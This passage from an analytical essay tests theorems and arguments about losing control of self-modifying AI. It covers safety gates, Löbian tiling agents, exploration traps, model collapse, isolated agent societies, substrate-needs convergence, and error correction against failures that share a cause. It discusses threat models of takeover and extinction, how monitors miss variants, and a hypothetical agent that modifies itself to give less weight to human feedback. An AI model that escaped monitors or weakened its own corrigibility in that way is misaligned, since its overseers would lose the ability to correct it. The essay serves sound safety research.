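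A computer that performs a billion steps a second performs about 3 × 10¹⁸ in a century. In the worst case, predicting what it will do over that century would take a similar computer about a century. A computer a thousand times faster would need about five weeks. Many programs are far easier to predict. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time needs n steps, but the total can be found in a few operations with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

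These results don't support Landry's claim as he states it. With enough computing power, it is always possible to predict what a program will do if it is cut off from the world and runs for a limited time. The theorems show that the prediction may take about as much computing power as the program itself uses. They also concern exact answers for every program, so they don't rule out rough forecasts for a particular one.

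Landry could reply that the interactions he has in mind involve the whole Earth, which no computer can simulate in full. That seems to me a better argument, but the obstacles would then be physical ones, missing measurements and the growth of small errors, so he would have to give up the claim that logic alone settles the question. Dakara objected that humanity faces the same unknowns with or without a superintelligence. Landry answered that a superintelligence would have far more power. That would make its mistakes worse, but it would not by itself make them harder to predict.

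The worst case also matters for Dakara's proposal to run 10,000 simulations of 100,000 years each. Even with a separate computer for each simulation, each would have to run 100,000 times faster than the world it represents to finish within a year. If the simulated world has to include the superintelligence itself, there may be no exact method that fast. Dakara did call the simulations approximate, and an approximation can run fast enough if it leaves enough out, but it is hard to know what can safely be left out.

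### Random programs and designed ones

Cristian Calude and Michael Stay showed in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008) that approximate answers to the halting problem can be very good on average. They considered random programs of a given length and assumed a computable probability distribution over running times. For any error rate above zero, one can then calculate a waiting time after which a program that is still running has less than that chance of ever halting, so a checker can wait that long and then guess that the program will never halt.

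However, "quickly" can mean a very large number of steps here. In one of their results, the late halting times that they show to be rare begin at around 2^N steps for a program of N bits, which is about 10³⁰¹ steps for a program of 1,000 bits. Engineers also don't choose AI systems at random, so a low error rate over random programs may not carry over to the systems they build. Still, the result shows that an undecidable problem can allow useful approximate answers.

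Melo and colleagues propose choosing programs that are easy to check. They start with components that have some proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Engineers could build any number of different systems this way, all with the same property. For example, a standard neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always halts, and adding more layers doesn't change that. If its input has L bits, checking all 2^L inputs would show whether it ever gives an unacceptable output. It takes less computation to test each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. In the greenhouse, a final step could keep every thermostat setting between 10 and 30 degrees, whatever rule the program had invented.

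Engineers put such a network in a loop when they turn a language model into an agent that acts repeatedly, and the loop can remove the guarantee that it halts. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They want the number of cases to check to be nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2^1,000,000. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ cases a second would finish 2⁸⁰ in two weeks. An argument that requires unlimited running time doesn't apply to a system with such a counter, because the system must stop, though it might still do harm before then.

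Melo and colleagues also write that guaranteeing that a program halts makes its other properties decidable, but this is true only if its inputs are limited too. A program that takes an even number greater than 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes halts on every input. Goldbach's conjecture is that this program never reports "no". Melo and colleagues' neural networks avoid this problem because the inputs have a fixed length. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned, and that someone still has to define which outputs are acceptable.

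Self-modification makes such guarantees harder to keep. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for some ways of modifying programs, no procedure can tell in every case whether the next modification will leave a program's safety unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of being as safe after the modification as before it. He concludes that nobody can certify continued safety unless the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

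That doesn't follow, because a procedure that fails on some programs may succeed on others. The greenhouse program could adopt a new heating rule every winter while its final step kept every setting between 10 and 30 degrees. If the program couldn't rewrite that step, it would be possible to prove that the settings would stay within those limits. That condition is hard to meet for an agent that can change its own code. Even a correct setting won't keep the plants warm if the boiler breaks. But Gumbau Mezquita says that his theorem doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

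### Why no date follows

Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, yet people open apps every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory "cannot answer this question". The lack of a general checker supports claim (a), that no guarantee is available, but is compatible with any failure rate, including zero.

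To estimate the hazard from checking errors, we would need to know at least the share of proposed modifications that are harmful and the share of those that the checker accepts. If one modification in a thousand is harmful and the checker misses one harmful modification in a thousand, the hazard is one in a million per modification, and an agent that modifies itself 1,000 times a day is more likely than not to fail within two years. If the checker accepts only modifications with correct proofs of safety, and the proofs cover every relevant kind of harm, the hazard from this source is zero. Rice's theorem holds in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine which one applies.

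The "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate doesn't supply the missing numbers either. If engineers could make a checker's errors as rare as they liked, they could hold the risk from the nth modification to 0.01/n², and the total risk would stay below 1.7 per cent. The theorem doesn't address whether ever stricter checks would be practical.

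## Theorems about agents that modify themselves many times

Rice's theorem does not determine how often a checker makes mistakes. Other theorems concern a particular kind of checker, reasoner or learner that changes repeatedly, and most describe what happens in the limit. To see whether they apply to the next century, we need to know which quantity grows without bound, what follows after a finite number of steps, and which change of assumption would reverse the conclusion.

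### Gates that screen each modification

Scrivens considers a system that keeps proposing modifications to its own parameters, and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe modification with probability δₙ (the false acceptance rate) and a safe one with probability TPRₙ (the true acceptance rate). Scrivens calls the process safe self-improvement if the sum of the δₙ is finite and the sum of the TPRₙ is infinite. The second condition excludes gates that keep a system safe by rejecting nearly everything.

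Suppose the gate is a classifier that scores each modification and accepts those above a threshold, and suppose the scores of safe and unsafe modifications overlap. Raising the threshold to accept fewer unsafe modifications then means rejecting more safe ones too. Scrivens proves that TPRₙ is at most C × δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is a number below 1. For example, if δₙ falls as 1/n² and β is 3/4, TPRₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^1.5, which also has a finite sum. The same happens whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, provided the two sets of scores overlap enough. The expected number of improvements the gate ever accepts is then finite.

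Under this theorem, designers have to choose between letting risk accumulate and ending self-improvement. A gate that keeps its total risk finite eventually stops the system from modifying itself, and a system that no longer changes may stay under control indefinitely, so the theorem does not prove that control will fail.

It also has a gap, which Scrivens acknowledges. A false acceptance rate proportional to 1/(n ln² n) is summable but falls more slowly than 1/n^p for any p above 1. He says a classifier might then meet both conditions. It does if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, because the total of the TPRₙ then grows without limit, though extremely slowly. So a slightly different schedule of risks is enough to reverse the result about infinitely many steps.

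A separate theorem has no such gap and does not rely on taking a limit. If a gate screens N modifications and its false acceptance rates add up to at most B, its true acceptance rates add up to at most N × TPR(B/N), where TPR(B/N) is the highest true acceptance rate any classifier can achieve with a false acceptance rate of B/N.

Take N = 10,000 and B = 1, and suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for unsafe modifications and on 1 for safe ones. The best plan is to spread the risk evenly, which allows a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 at every step and requires a threshold of 3.72. A safe modification exceeds that threshold only 0.33 per cent of the time, so even if all 10,000 proposals were safe, the gate would accept about 33 of them. Going through all 10,000 proposals would take ten days at 1,000 a day, or 27 years at one a day.

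A budget of 1 is also generous. If every proposal were unsafe, the gate would have a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one. If one in a hundred were unsafe, the chance would be about 1 per cent. The table compares this budget with one a hundred times smaller. The last column is for a gate that accepts no unsafe proposals and half of the safe ones, the comparison Scrivens uses.

| Proposals | Most improvements accepted, B = 1 | Most improvements accepted, B = 0.01 | Error-free gate |
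| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 0.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 2.0 | 500,000 |

Real scores may separate safe from unsafe modifications much less well. Scrivens reports separations of 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations in three physical systems. With a separation of 0.09, the ceiling for 10,000 proposals and a budget of 1 drops from 33 to about 1.4.

A gate can escape the ceiling by proving that modifications are safe. In Scrivens's example, engineers have verified that a controller always stays at least a distance m from any obstacle in a list of scenarios. If changing the parameters by one unit can move the controller's path by at most L, changing them by less than m/L can't cause a collision. The gate accepts every modification within that radius and rejects all others, so its false acceptance rate is zero. In the greenhouse, if the temperature always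 stays at least 5 degrees inside the limits and a unit change in the rules shifts it by at most 2 degrees, the gate can accept any change smaller than 2.5 units.

In a test on a controller with 240 parameters, all 200 modifications inside the radius were safe, and the gate accepted about 29 per cent of the safe proposals. Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. However, he had to estimate L for that test, and "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value.

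The escape is narrower than the table suggests, because this gate accepts only modifications close to the original controller. All 500,000 could therefore be small variations on one design. Scrivens used a formula to calculate the radius for four language-model architectures and found that between 2.3 and 11.6 ordinary training steps fitted inside it. To go beyond that radius, someone has to verify a new starting point, and the theorem puts no limit on how hard that will be.

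### Agents that must trust their successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Tiling is difficult because an agent has to trust a successor whose decisions it can't foresee in detail.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T and builds a successor only after proving that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor will also reason in T and act only on proofs of safety. To approve it, the agent needs the general principle that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. But Löb's theorem (1955) implies that a system like T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. If T could prove the principle for every action, it would also prove that every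 action is safe, including the unsafe ones.

*Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. An agent can avoid it by building successors that use a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. An agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor of this kind.

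The obstacle therefore applies to an endless line of successors. For any fixed number n of successors, a designer can start with Tₙ. A system that replaced itself a billion times a second for a century would need n to be about 3 × 10¹⁸, which has only 19 digits. Using a larger n doesn't require much more faith, because if everything T₀ proves is true, then so is everything proved by T₁, T₂ and every later system in the series. The designer also doesn't have to choose n in advance. An agent that uses all the Tₙ together can trust any one of them, so it can choose the length of the line when it builds its first successor.

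When the sequence of agents ends, the last agent builds no successor because it finds no proof that would allow it to. It doesn't lose control of anything. Trouble would begin only if someone relaxed the proof requirement because the agent had stopped improving.

Limiting an agent's memory doesn't by itself remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for agents with limited resources, as Critch (2016) proves in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of requiring certainty, though he did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility do tile.

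Researchers have also looked for ways to keep the strength of the proof system constant. Parametric polymorphism replaces the index that counts down with an unspecified number κ. In the comments on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong post, one participant responds to the suspicion that a line of such agents must also be finite in effect, because some agent in it would discover that κ was too small. The participant says that an agent of this type never discovers anything about κ and can always approve a copy of itself, though the approach has drawbacks elsewhere.

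The *Tiling Agents* results concern agents that never act on a mistaken proof. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, allow the agent to choose slightly worse actions than the best available. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ below 1. At the start, its choices cost it at most ε in expected discounted value. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

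min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent can lose at most 100. The bound on its loss is about 0.03 at step 100 and 1.5 at step 500. By step 918 it has reached 100, so it no longer rules out a total loss. With γ = 0.999, the agent can lose more, but the bound doesn't reach the maximum loss until about step 11,500.

This happens because the agent discounts future losses. At the start, a loss of 100 at step 918 counts as about 0.01, which is within the agent's tolerance for error, so it may turn itself into something that will later behave disastrously. Of the formulas in this group, this one comes closest to giving a date. But it describes the worst case, which some agents nearly reach, and doesn't give the probability that any particular agent will. Tětek and colleagues also assume that nobody can correct the agent once it is running.

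The deterioration doesn't occur if the agent optimises perfectly, because such an agent has no reason to adopt a policy it judges to be worse. Mistaken beliefs, slightly wrong goals or too much impatience can still make it perform badly, but the ability to modify itself doesn't make the worst case worse over time.

### Agents that must keep exploring

To do as well as possible, a learner has to try unfamiliar actions, and some of them are fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a version of this for agents that learn from rewards. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the difference between its expected reward and the highest expected reward achievable from its present position shrinks to zero. In a weaker version, only the average difference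 has to shrink to zero.

Asymptotic optimality requires only that an agent eventually do as well as it can from its present position, so a completely ruined agent can still satisfy it. Once an agent has fallen into a trap that it can't leave, every policy earns equally little, and it is already doing as well as it can.

Suppose the greenhouse has a lever that the program has never pulled. In some possible world, the lever starts producing a large reward at step one billion. A program that gave up testing the lever would miss the reward and fail to be optimal in that world. Since the definition covers every computable world, the program has to keep testing the lever, along with everything else it might do.

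The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings rewards approaching the maximum for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. In a heaven, the agent could stop exploring because it would have nothing left to gain. Under this assumption, they prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. They call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

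The theorem covers any event, so we can apply it to loss of control. The agent will eventually either cause loss of control or lose the means to cause it. The second outcome would satisfy anyone who wants to keep the greenhouse plants alive, and it might happen because the gardener locked the heating controls behind a door. The theorem doesn't determine which outcome is more likely.

The theorem doesn't imply a date either. An agent could do nothing for its first billion years, then begin to explore, and still be asymptotically optimal, because the definition concerns only the limit. For any finite period, the theorem covers some agent that survives it.

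The theorem applies to agents that can exist in principle. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one, called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq meets the stronger definition as long as it looks only a limited distance ahead.

A designer can avoid the conclusion by giving up on optimality in every computable world. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with permanent traps, it did better than both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee is only as safe as the mentor's exploration, but it doesn't need to try everything.

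Much research on learning agents instead assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. This makes every mistake reversible and rules out loss of control by definition, so research that relies on it can't help us judge how soon control might be lost.

### Models trained on their own output

Language models can be trained in a series, each learning from text that the previous one wrote. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the resulting decline "model collapse". They found that small errors accumulate over the generations and that rare kinds of data disappear first. Many readers concluded that any model that learned from its own output would eventually become useless.

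Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the outcome depends on what happens to the old data. In the simplest version of their argument, a program estimates a single number, say the average temperature in the greenhouse, from a batch of noisy readings. Let s be the expected squared error of an estimate from one batch of real readings. Each new generation of the program produces a batch of artificial readings scattered around the latest estimate.

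If the new batch replaces all earlier ones, the next estimate inherits the previous error and adds a fresh one of the same size:

eₙ = eₙ₋₁ + ηₙ

where eₙ is the error in generation n and ηₙ is the fresh error. The fresh errors are independent, so the expected squared error after n generations is n × s. It grows without limit, though only in proportion to the number of generations.

If the program keeps every batch and averages all of them, the new batch makes up only 1/n of the data in generation n, so

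eₙ = eₙ₋₁ + ηₙ/n.

The expected squared error is then s × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds s × π²/6, or about 1.64s. After 100 generations, the error is 100s with replacement and 1.63s with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data. A hazard of 0.01/n² also has a finite total, because the sum of 1/n² is finite.

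In this model, both results hold after any number of generations, so the difference shows up after finitely many. In the accumulating version, the real readings make up a shrinking share of the data but still keep the error bounded. The drawback is that the hundredth generation has to process a hundred batches.

Later work has tested how far this reassurance extends. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Joshua Kazdan and colleagues let data accumulate but gave each generation a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly, without the runaway decline they saw when they replaced the data. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues instead measured whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows. They found that improvement can stop if even a small, fixed share of the data is artificial, so a bounded error can still be serious.

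In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature, some of them conflicting, which explains part of the disagreement about whether collapse is inevitable. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Bingji Yi and colleagues added an outside verifier that filters the synthetic data. In their linear model, the estimates improve at first but eventually settle on the values the verifier uses as its standard, so an imperfect verifier limits the error but doesn't remove it.

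### Isolated societies of agents

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the safety of a society of language-model agents that produce text, train on it and produce more. They argue that such a society can't continuously evolve itself, remain completely isolated from human correction and stay just as safe, all at the same time. In the subtitle, they describe safety as "always vanishing" in self-evolving AI societies.

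They represent human standards as an ideal probability distribution π* over possible outputs. Isolation means that, given the society's present state, its next state doesn't depend on π*. The state then can't gain information about π* from one round to the next:

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where Θₜ is the state in round t, and I, the mutual information, is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The sign is "at most", so the information may also stay the same for ever. It does so in a society that never changes, and in one that changes but keeps an untouched copy of its original model. Storing such a copy needs no contact with people. One of the remedies that Wang and colleagues suggest is in fact to compare the agents with the original model every so often and restore an earlier version if they have drifted too far.

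An agent can also have information about safety without behaving safely. For example, an encrypted rulebook contains all the information in the original, but an agent that can't read it won't follow the rules.

Wang and colleagues' theorem about decline adds further assumptions. Suppose the society trains on N outputs per round, and some kind of safe output has a probability of about 1/N. If N is 1,000, that kind of output is missing from about 37 per cent of the training batches. The theorem assumes that when an output and everything similar to it are missing, its expected probability in the next round shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. The paper gives no value for the fraction or the remainder, and the assumption doesn't cover rounds in which the output does appear. The theorem describes pressure during a stage when some safe outputs have already become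 rare, and it doesn't take any quantity to infinity. Its formal conclusion, that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves toward the degradation of safety, doesn't imply a rate.

Rare unsafe outputs are as likely to disappear from the training data as rare safe ones. Suppose 1 per cent of outputs are unsafe at first, and every new model exactly reproduces the proportions in the last 1,000 outputs. Chance will change the proportions until only one kind is left, which takes about 110 rounds on average. That kind will be the unsafe one in only one run out of a hundred. For safety to decline in most runs, something must favour unsafe outputs, such as a filter that rewards agents for agreeing with one another. The model of Wang and colleagues allows for such filters but doesn't require them to favour unsafe outputs.

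Wang and colleagues' measure of danger also counts some harmless changes. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π*, the human standard, from the society's outputs, and it becomes large when the society rarely produces outputs that are common under π*. A society that answered every question with the same polite refusal would have an extremely high divergence without ever saying anything harmful. Wang and colleagues treat this narrowing as one of two ways for safety to decline, the other being a shift toward unsafe outputs. Narrowing may well make a system useless, but it is loss of control only if the lost outputs were needed to keep the system's effects within limits, as a frost warning might be. They also ran 20 rounds of self-evolution with small models and reported that safety declined, but their theorem didn't predict the size of the decline.

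### Learning capacity and later correction

A self-modifying agent may also lose the ability to learn reliably. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that can enlarge the set of rules it considers when learning from examples. The paper measures the set's size by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. If the VC dimension is too high for the amount of data, the agent can find a rule that fits all its examples by luck but fails on new ones.

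They prove that a guarantee of reliable learning, whatever the source of the data, survives self-modification if and only if all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension, which is a measure of capacity. Suppose an agent separates two groups of numbers with a polynomial, starting with a straight line and raising the degree by one at every modification. After n modifications, its VC dimension is n + 2. That is finite for every n, so the guarantee fails only if the modifications never end. After a thousand modifications, the agent needs about 500 times as much data as at the start to keep the same guarantee, and that data may or may not be easy to get.

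A cap on capacity restores the guarantee. The agent must also apply a second test, accepting a modification only if it reduces errors on separate data by a set margin. With high probability, every accepted modification then lowers the true error rate by at least τ, so the number of modifications can't exceed the total possible improvement divided by τ. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best achievable rate is 10 per cent and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 modifications. As with a strict gate in Scrivens's theorem, the agent eventually stops changing. The guarantee also requires that the agent can't weaken the two tests, or that any change to them preserves the cap.

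Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that self-modification can take an agent past the point where human correction works, even though it still behaves well on familiar tests. In one of their examples, an agent learns from both task success and human feedback, and its modifications gradually reduce the weight it gives to the feedback. Ten modifications would reduce that weight to about a thousandth of its original value if each halved it, but it would take about 690 if each reduced it by 1 per cent.

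## The evolutionary argument and the reply from error correction

Substrate-needs convergence concerns a population of parts, whereas the theorems about repeated self-modification concern a single agent. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of posts on the theory, restricts it to AI systems that form self-sufficient machine ecosystems. *Limits to Control* defines such a system as one that keeps learning new functions and needs neither humans nor any other organic life. The argument therefore doesn't cover an AI system that still depends on human engineers and power-station staff, and any estimate it gives of when control will be lost has to be measured from the day the machinery no longer needs them.

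### The premises

Petillo presents the argument in nine steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. No system, however intelligent, can completely measure, model or steer the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of those effects will be new parts that promote growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours these parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
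5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. Growth gradually becomes the system's goal in practice.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines have the advantage when the two compete.
9. The system therefore ends up destroying all biological life, whatever values it started with.

The variation in steps 2 and 3 includes newly learned code, altered hardware and old components connected in new ways, as well as bits flipped by cosmic rays. Ellen explains that the parts must keep changing because every physical component wears out and the system has to make replacements, which requires maintaining mines, chemical plants and factories. Components are replaced and copied more often if their side effects happen to help this industry, without any planning. Ellen's example from biology is *Toxoplasma*,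 a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats and the parasite reaches its next host.

Step 4 applies only to differences that get copied. If a cosmic ray damages a chip, the factory builds the replacement from a stored design, so the damage disappears with the old chip. Changes to designs, software and learned weights do pass to later copies, so selection could act on them. An engineer could measure how many of the changes in a real system get copied.

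In support of step 7, Petillo points out that making silicon wafers involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. But chip factories operate next to towns, so these conditions threaten everyone only if the factories keep spreading, which depends on the earlier steps. Critics have suggested that the machines could leave Earth or rebuild themselves from biological materials. Ellen replied that some would stay, because leaving takes a lot of resources and selection would favour machines that didn't spend them. He accepted that the argument would apply weakly or not at all to a system made of living tissue, but such a system would no longer be artificial.

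Most of the dispute concerns step 5. Petillo agrees that the conclusion fails without it. His post leaves out the proof, which he later said depends on mathematics from control theory beyond his understanding. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen answered that people would first need to spend considerable time learning the shape of the argument. Landry and Anders Sandberg, a futurist formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, have worked on a mathematical model of the problem. One sceptic who had read the research proposal expected a theorem with premises so strong that people would learn little from it about real AI.

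Ellen's essay *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable* contains a weaker and a stronger version of the result. In the weaker version, nobody can establish a sound statistical guarantee that the chance of human extinction stays below a chosen limit, which is a form of claim (a), the lack of a guarantee. In the stronger version, the chance approaches certainty over the long term, which is the eventual claim (c). According to a footnote, the long term would be infinite in theory, but the relevant period in practice is "decades to centuries".

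### Landry's estimate

Another footnote in the essay contains a specific figure. Landry estimates that selection among the components of self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. The essay contrasts this with the 3.7 billion years between the origin of life and the point at which humans began to cause a mass extinction, and gives four reasons for the difference:

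- Machines can reuse functions that people have already built, whereas the first living things started from nothing.
- Standard hardware allows code to spread without moving much matter.
- Factories can reproduce hardware in days to months, whereas people take decades to reproduce.
- The conditions that machines need are further from Earth's present state than the conditions that people need, so machines would change the planet more.

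The essay doesn't derive the figure from these reasons, and neither do Petillo's posts. The reasons suggest that machines would evolve faster than life did, but the 500-year figure requires them to evolve over seven million times as fast. The third reason also compares machines with the wrong organisms. For most of those 3.7 billion years all life was microbial, and many microbes reproduce in hours. The fourth reason could even imply a longer time, since more distant conditions take longer to reach at a given speed. The relevant time for people is how soon conditions leave the range in which they can live.

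We can do this kind of calculation for heat. In *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Sandberg estimates that waste heat would warm the Earth by about one degree if we used a hundred times as much energy as today. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, that would take 233 years. Another 116 years would multiply energy use by a further ten, bringing the warming to roughly ten degrees. It is therefore easy to get a figure below 500 years if growth never stops, but step 5 was supposed to establish whether the system could stop it.

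### How long selection takes

Population genetics has a formula for how long a population must wait for a favoured variant to arise and succeed. Suppose a system has N components, and each produces a relevant change at a rate of μ per year. The population then produces Nμ such changes a year. Most of them disappear by chance while they are still rare, even if they are advantageous. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new variant with a small reproductive advantage s has a chance of only about 2s of establishing itself. The average wait for the first success is therefore about

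1/(2sNμ).

With a million components and an advantage of 1 per cent, the average wait is 50,000 years if a relevant change occurs once in a billion component-years (a component-year is one component running for one year). The chance of a success within 500 years is then about 1 per cent. If a relevant change occurs once in a million component-years, the average wait is 50 years, and a success within 500 years is almost certain. A 90 per cent chance within 500 years requires a rate of about one relevant change in four million component-years.

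The number of components matters just as much. With a trillion components, the lower of the two rates gives an average wait of 18 days. But the variant also has to spread, and it needs about 2,300 generations to reach half of a population that size. That takes about 190 years if the system replaces its components every month, and 2,300 years if it replaces them every year. A single successful variant may not be fatal either, and if extinction requires a series of them, each building on the last, the waits add up.

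The formula leaves out control. Suppose that monitors remove 2 per cent of the favoured components in each generation. The components' 1 per cent advantage then becomes a disadvantage of about 1 per cent. For a population of a million, a formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives a chance below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ that one of them takes over. So the monitors don't have to catch every variant at once, as long as they remove each kind faster than it spreads.

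Ellen replies that correction removes only the variants it can detect and leaves the others to grow. If so, μ should count only the favoured changes that escape detection. Monitors that miss one kind of change in a thousand would lengthen the 50-year wait to 50,000 years. The miss rate may not stay constant, because a variant that is slightly harder to detect survives longer and has more time to change again. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic through small steps like these. To date step 5, someone would have to measure how often a system produces changes that later copies inherit, selection favours and its monitors miss. No self-sufficient machinery exists to measure this in, but researchers could look for such changes in smaller systems that copy their own code.

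### Copies that check one another

Critics think that error correction could make the miss rate practically zero. One proposal is a large population of copies that repeatedly compare their entire software and shut down any copy that differs from the rest. Comparing checksums would take little computation. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. A 256-bit checksum misses a random change about once in 10⁷⁷ times. The critic who expected almost no corruption before heat death had such codes in mind.

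An obvious difficulty is that the checking equipment can fail too. John von Neumann studied this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). Suppose a gate, the basic switch of a computer, takes three copies of a signal and outputs the majority value, but makes an error with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

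ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the voter's error rate ε and the inputs' error rate η are both 1 per cent, the output is wrong 1.03 per cent of the time, so a single vote doesn't reduce the error rate when the voter is as unreliable as its inputs. Voting helps over many steps. After a signal passes through 100 ordinary gates, each with a 1 per cent error rate, it is wrong 43 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With a vote at every step, the error rate stays near 1.03 per cent however long the chain is. This works only if ε is below one sixth. Above that, errors accumulate until the output carries no information.

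Von Neumann got below the error rate of a single gate by replacing each wire with a bundle and treating the value on most of the bundle's wires as the signal. In his example, the gates fail once in 200 uses and a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes has to run eight hours between errors. He calculated that this takes bundles of about 14,000 wires. By his formula, doubling the bundle size would extend the eight hours to about two billion years.

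Péter Gács went further in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2001). A cellular automaton is an array of simple cells that repeatedly update their states based on their own and their neighbours' current states. Gács designed a one-dimensional automaton in which every cell can make an error at every step. Blocks of cells simulate larger and more reliable cells, blocks of those simulate still more reliable ones, and so on. This hierarchy exists only as software running on the faulty cells, so it must constantly repair itself. If the error rate is low enough, an infinite array can store information and compute with it forever.

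A finite array would eventually lose the information, as any machine of fixed size does if failure always remains possible. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Indefinite Survival Through Backup Copies* (2012) how slowly a system can grow and still avoid this. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of being lost on any day, independently of the others, and the system replaces lost copies overnight. It starts with three copies and adds another on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on. The hazards are then summable, and the chance that the system ever loses every copy is about one in 100,000, even over unlimited time. On the trillionth day, some 2.7 billion years later, it would need only 15 copies.

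Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman apply such reasoning to whole institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any intellectual work that people can. They argue that an institution run by AGI could preserve a detailed specification of its values, with error correction and copies in many places, and pursue them competently for millions and plausibly trillions of years. The institution would need enough power to defend itself, and they assume that its builders can give AI systems the values they intend. If they are right, step 5 is false for at least some designs. A stable institution could still be unsafe, however, because it would also preserve any mistake in its original values.

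### When the layers fail together

All these results require errors to be independent, or nearly so. A system might have ten layers of defence, each of which fails on 1 per cent of days and works again the next morning. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail on the same day with probability 10⁻²⁰, and the median wait for that day is about 10¹⁷ years. If instead 1 per cent of each layer's failures have a common cause that disables all ten at once, they fail together on one day in 10,000, and the median wait is about 19 years.

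| Layers | All failures independent | One failure in a million shared | One failure in 100 shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69 days | 69 days | 69 days |
| 2 | 19 years | 19 years | 9.6 years |
| 3 | 1,900 years | 1,900 years | 18.8 years |
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ years | 190,000 years | 19 years |

In the last column, increasing the layers from three to ten adds about two months, and increasing them to ten thousand would add almost nothing. Ten layers would have a median life of a billion years only if no more than about one failure in five billion were shared. Engineers who assess industrial safety systems call the shared fraction beta, and usually put it between 1 and 10 per cent for duplicated equipment.

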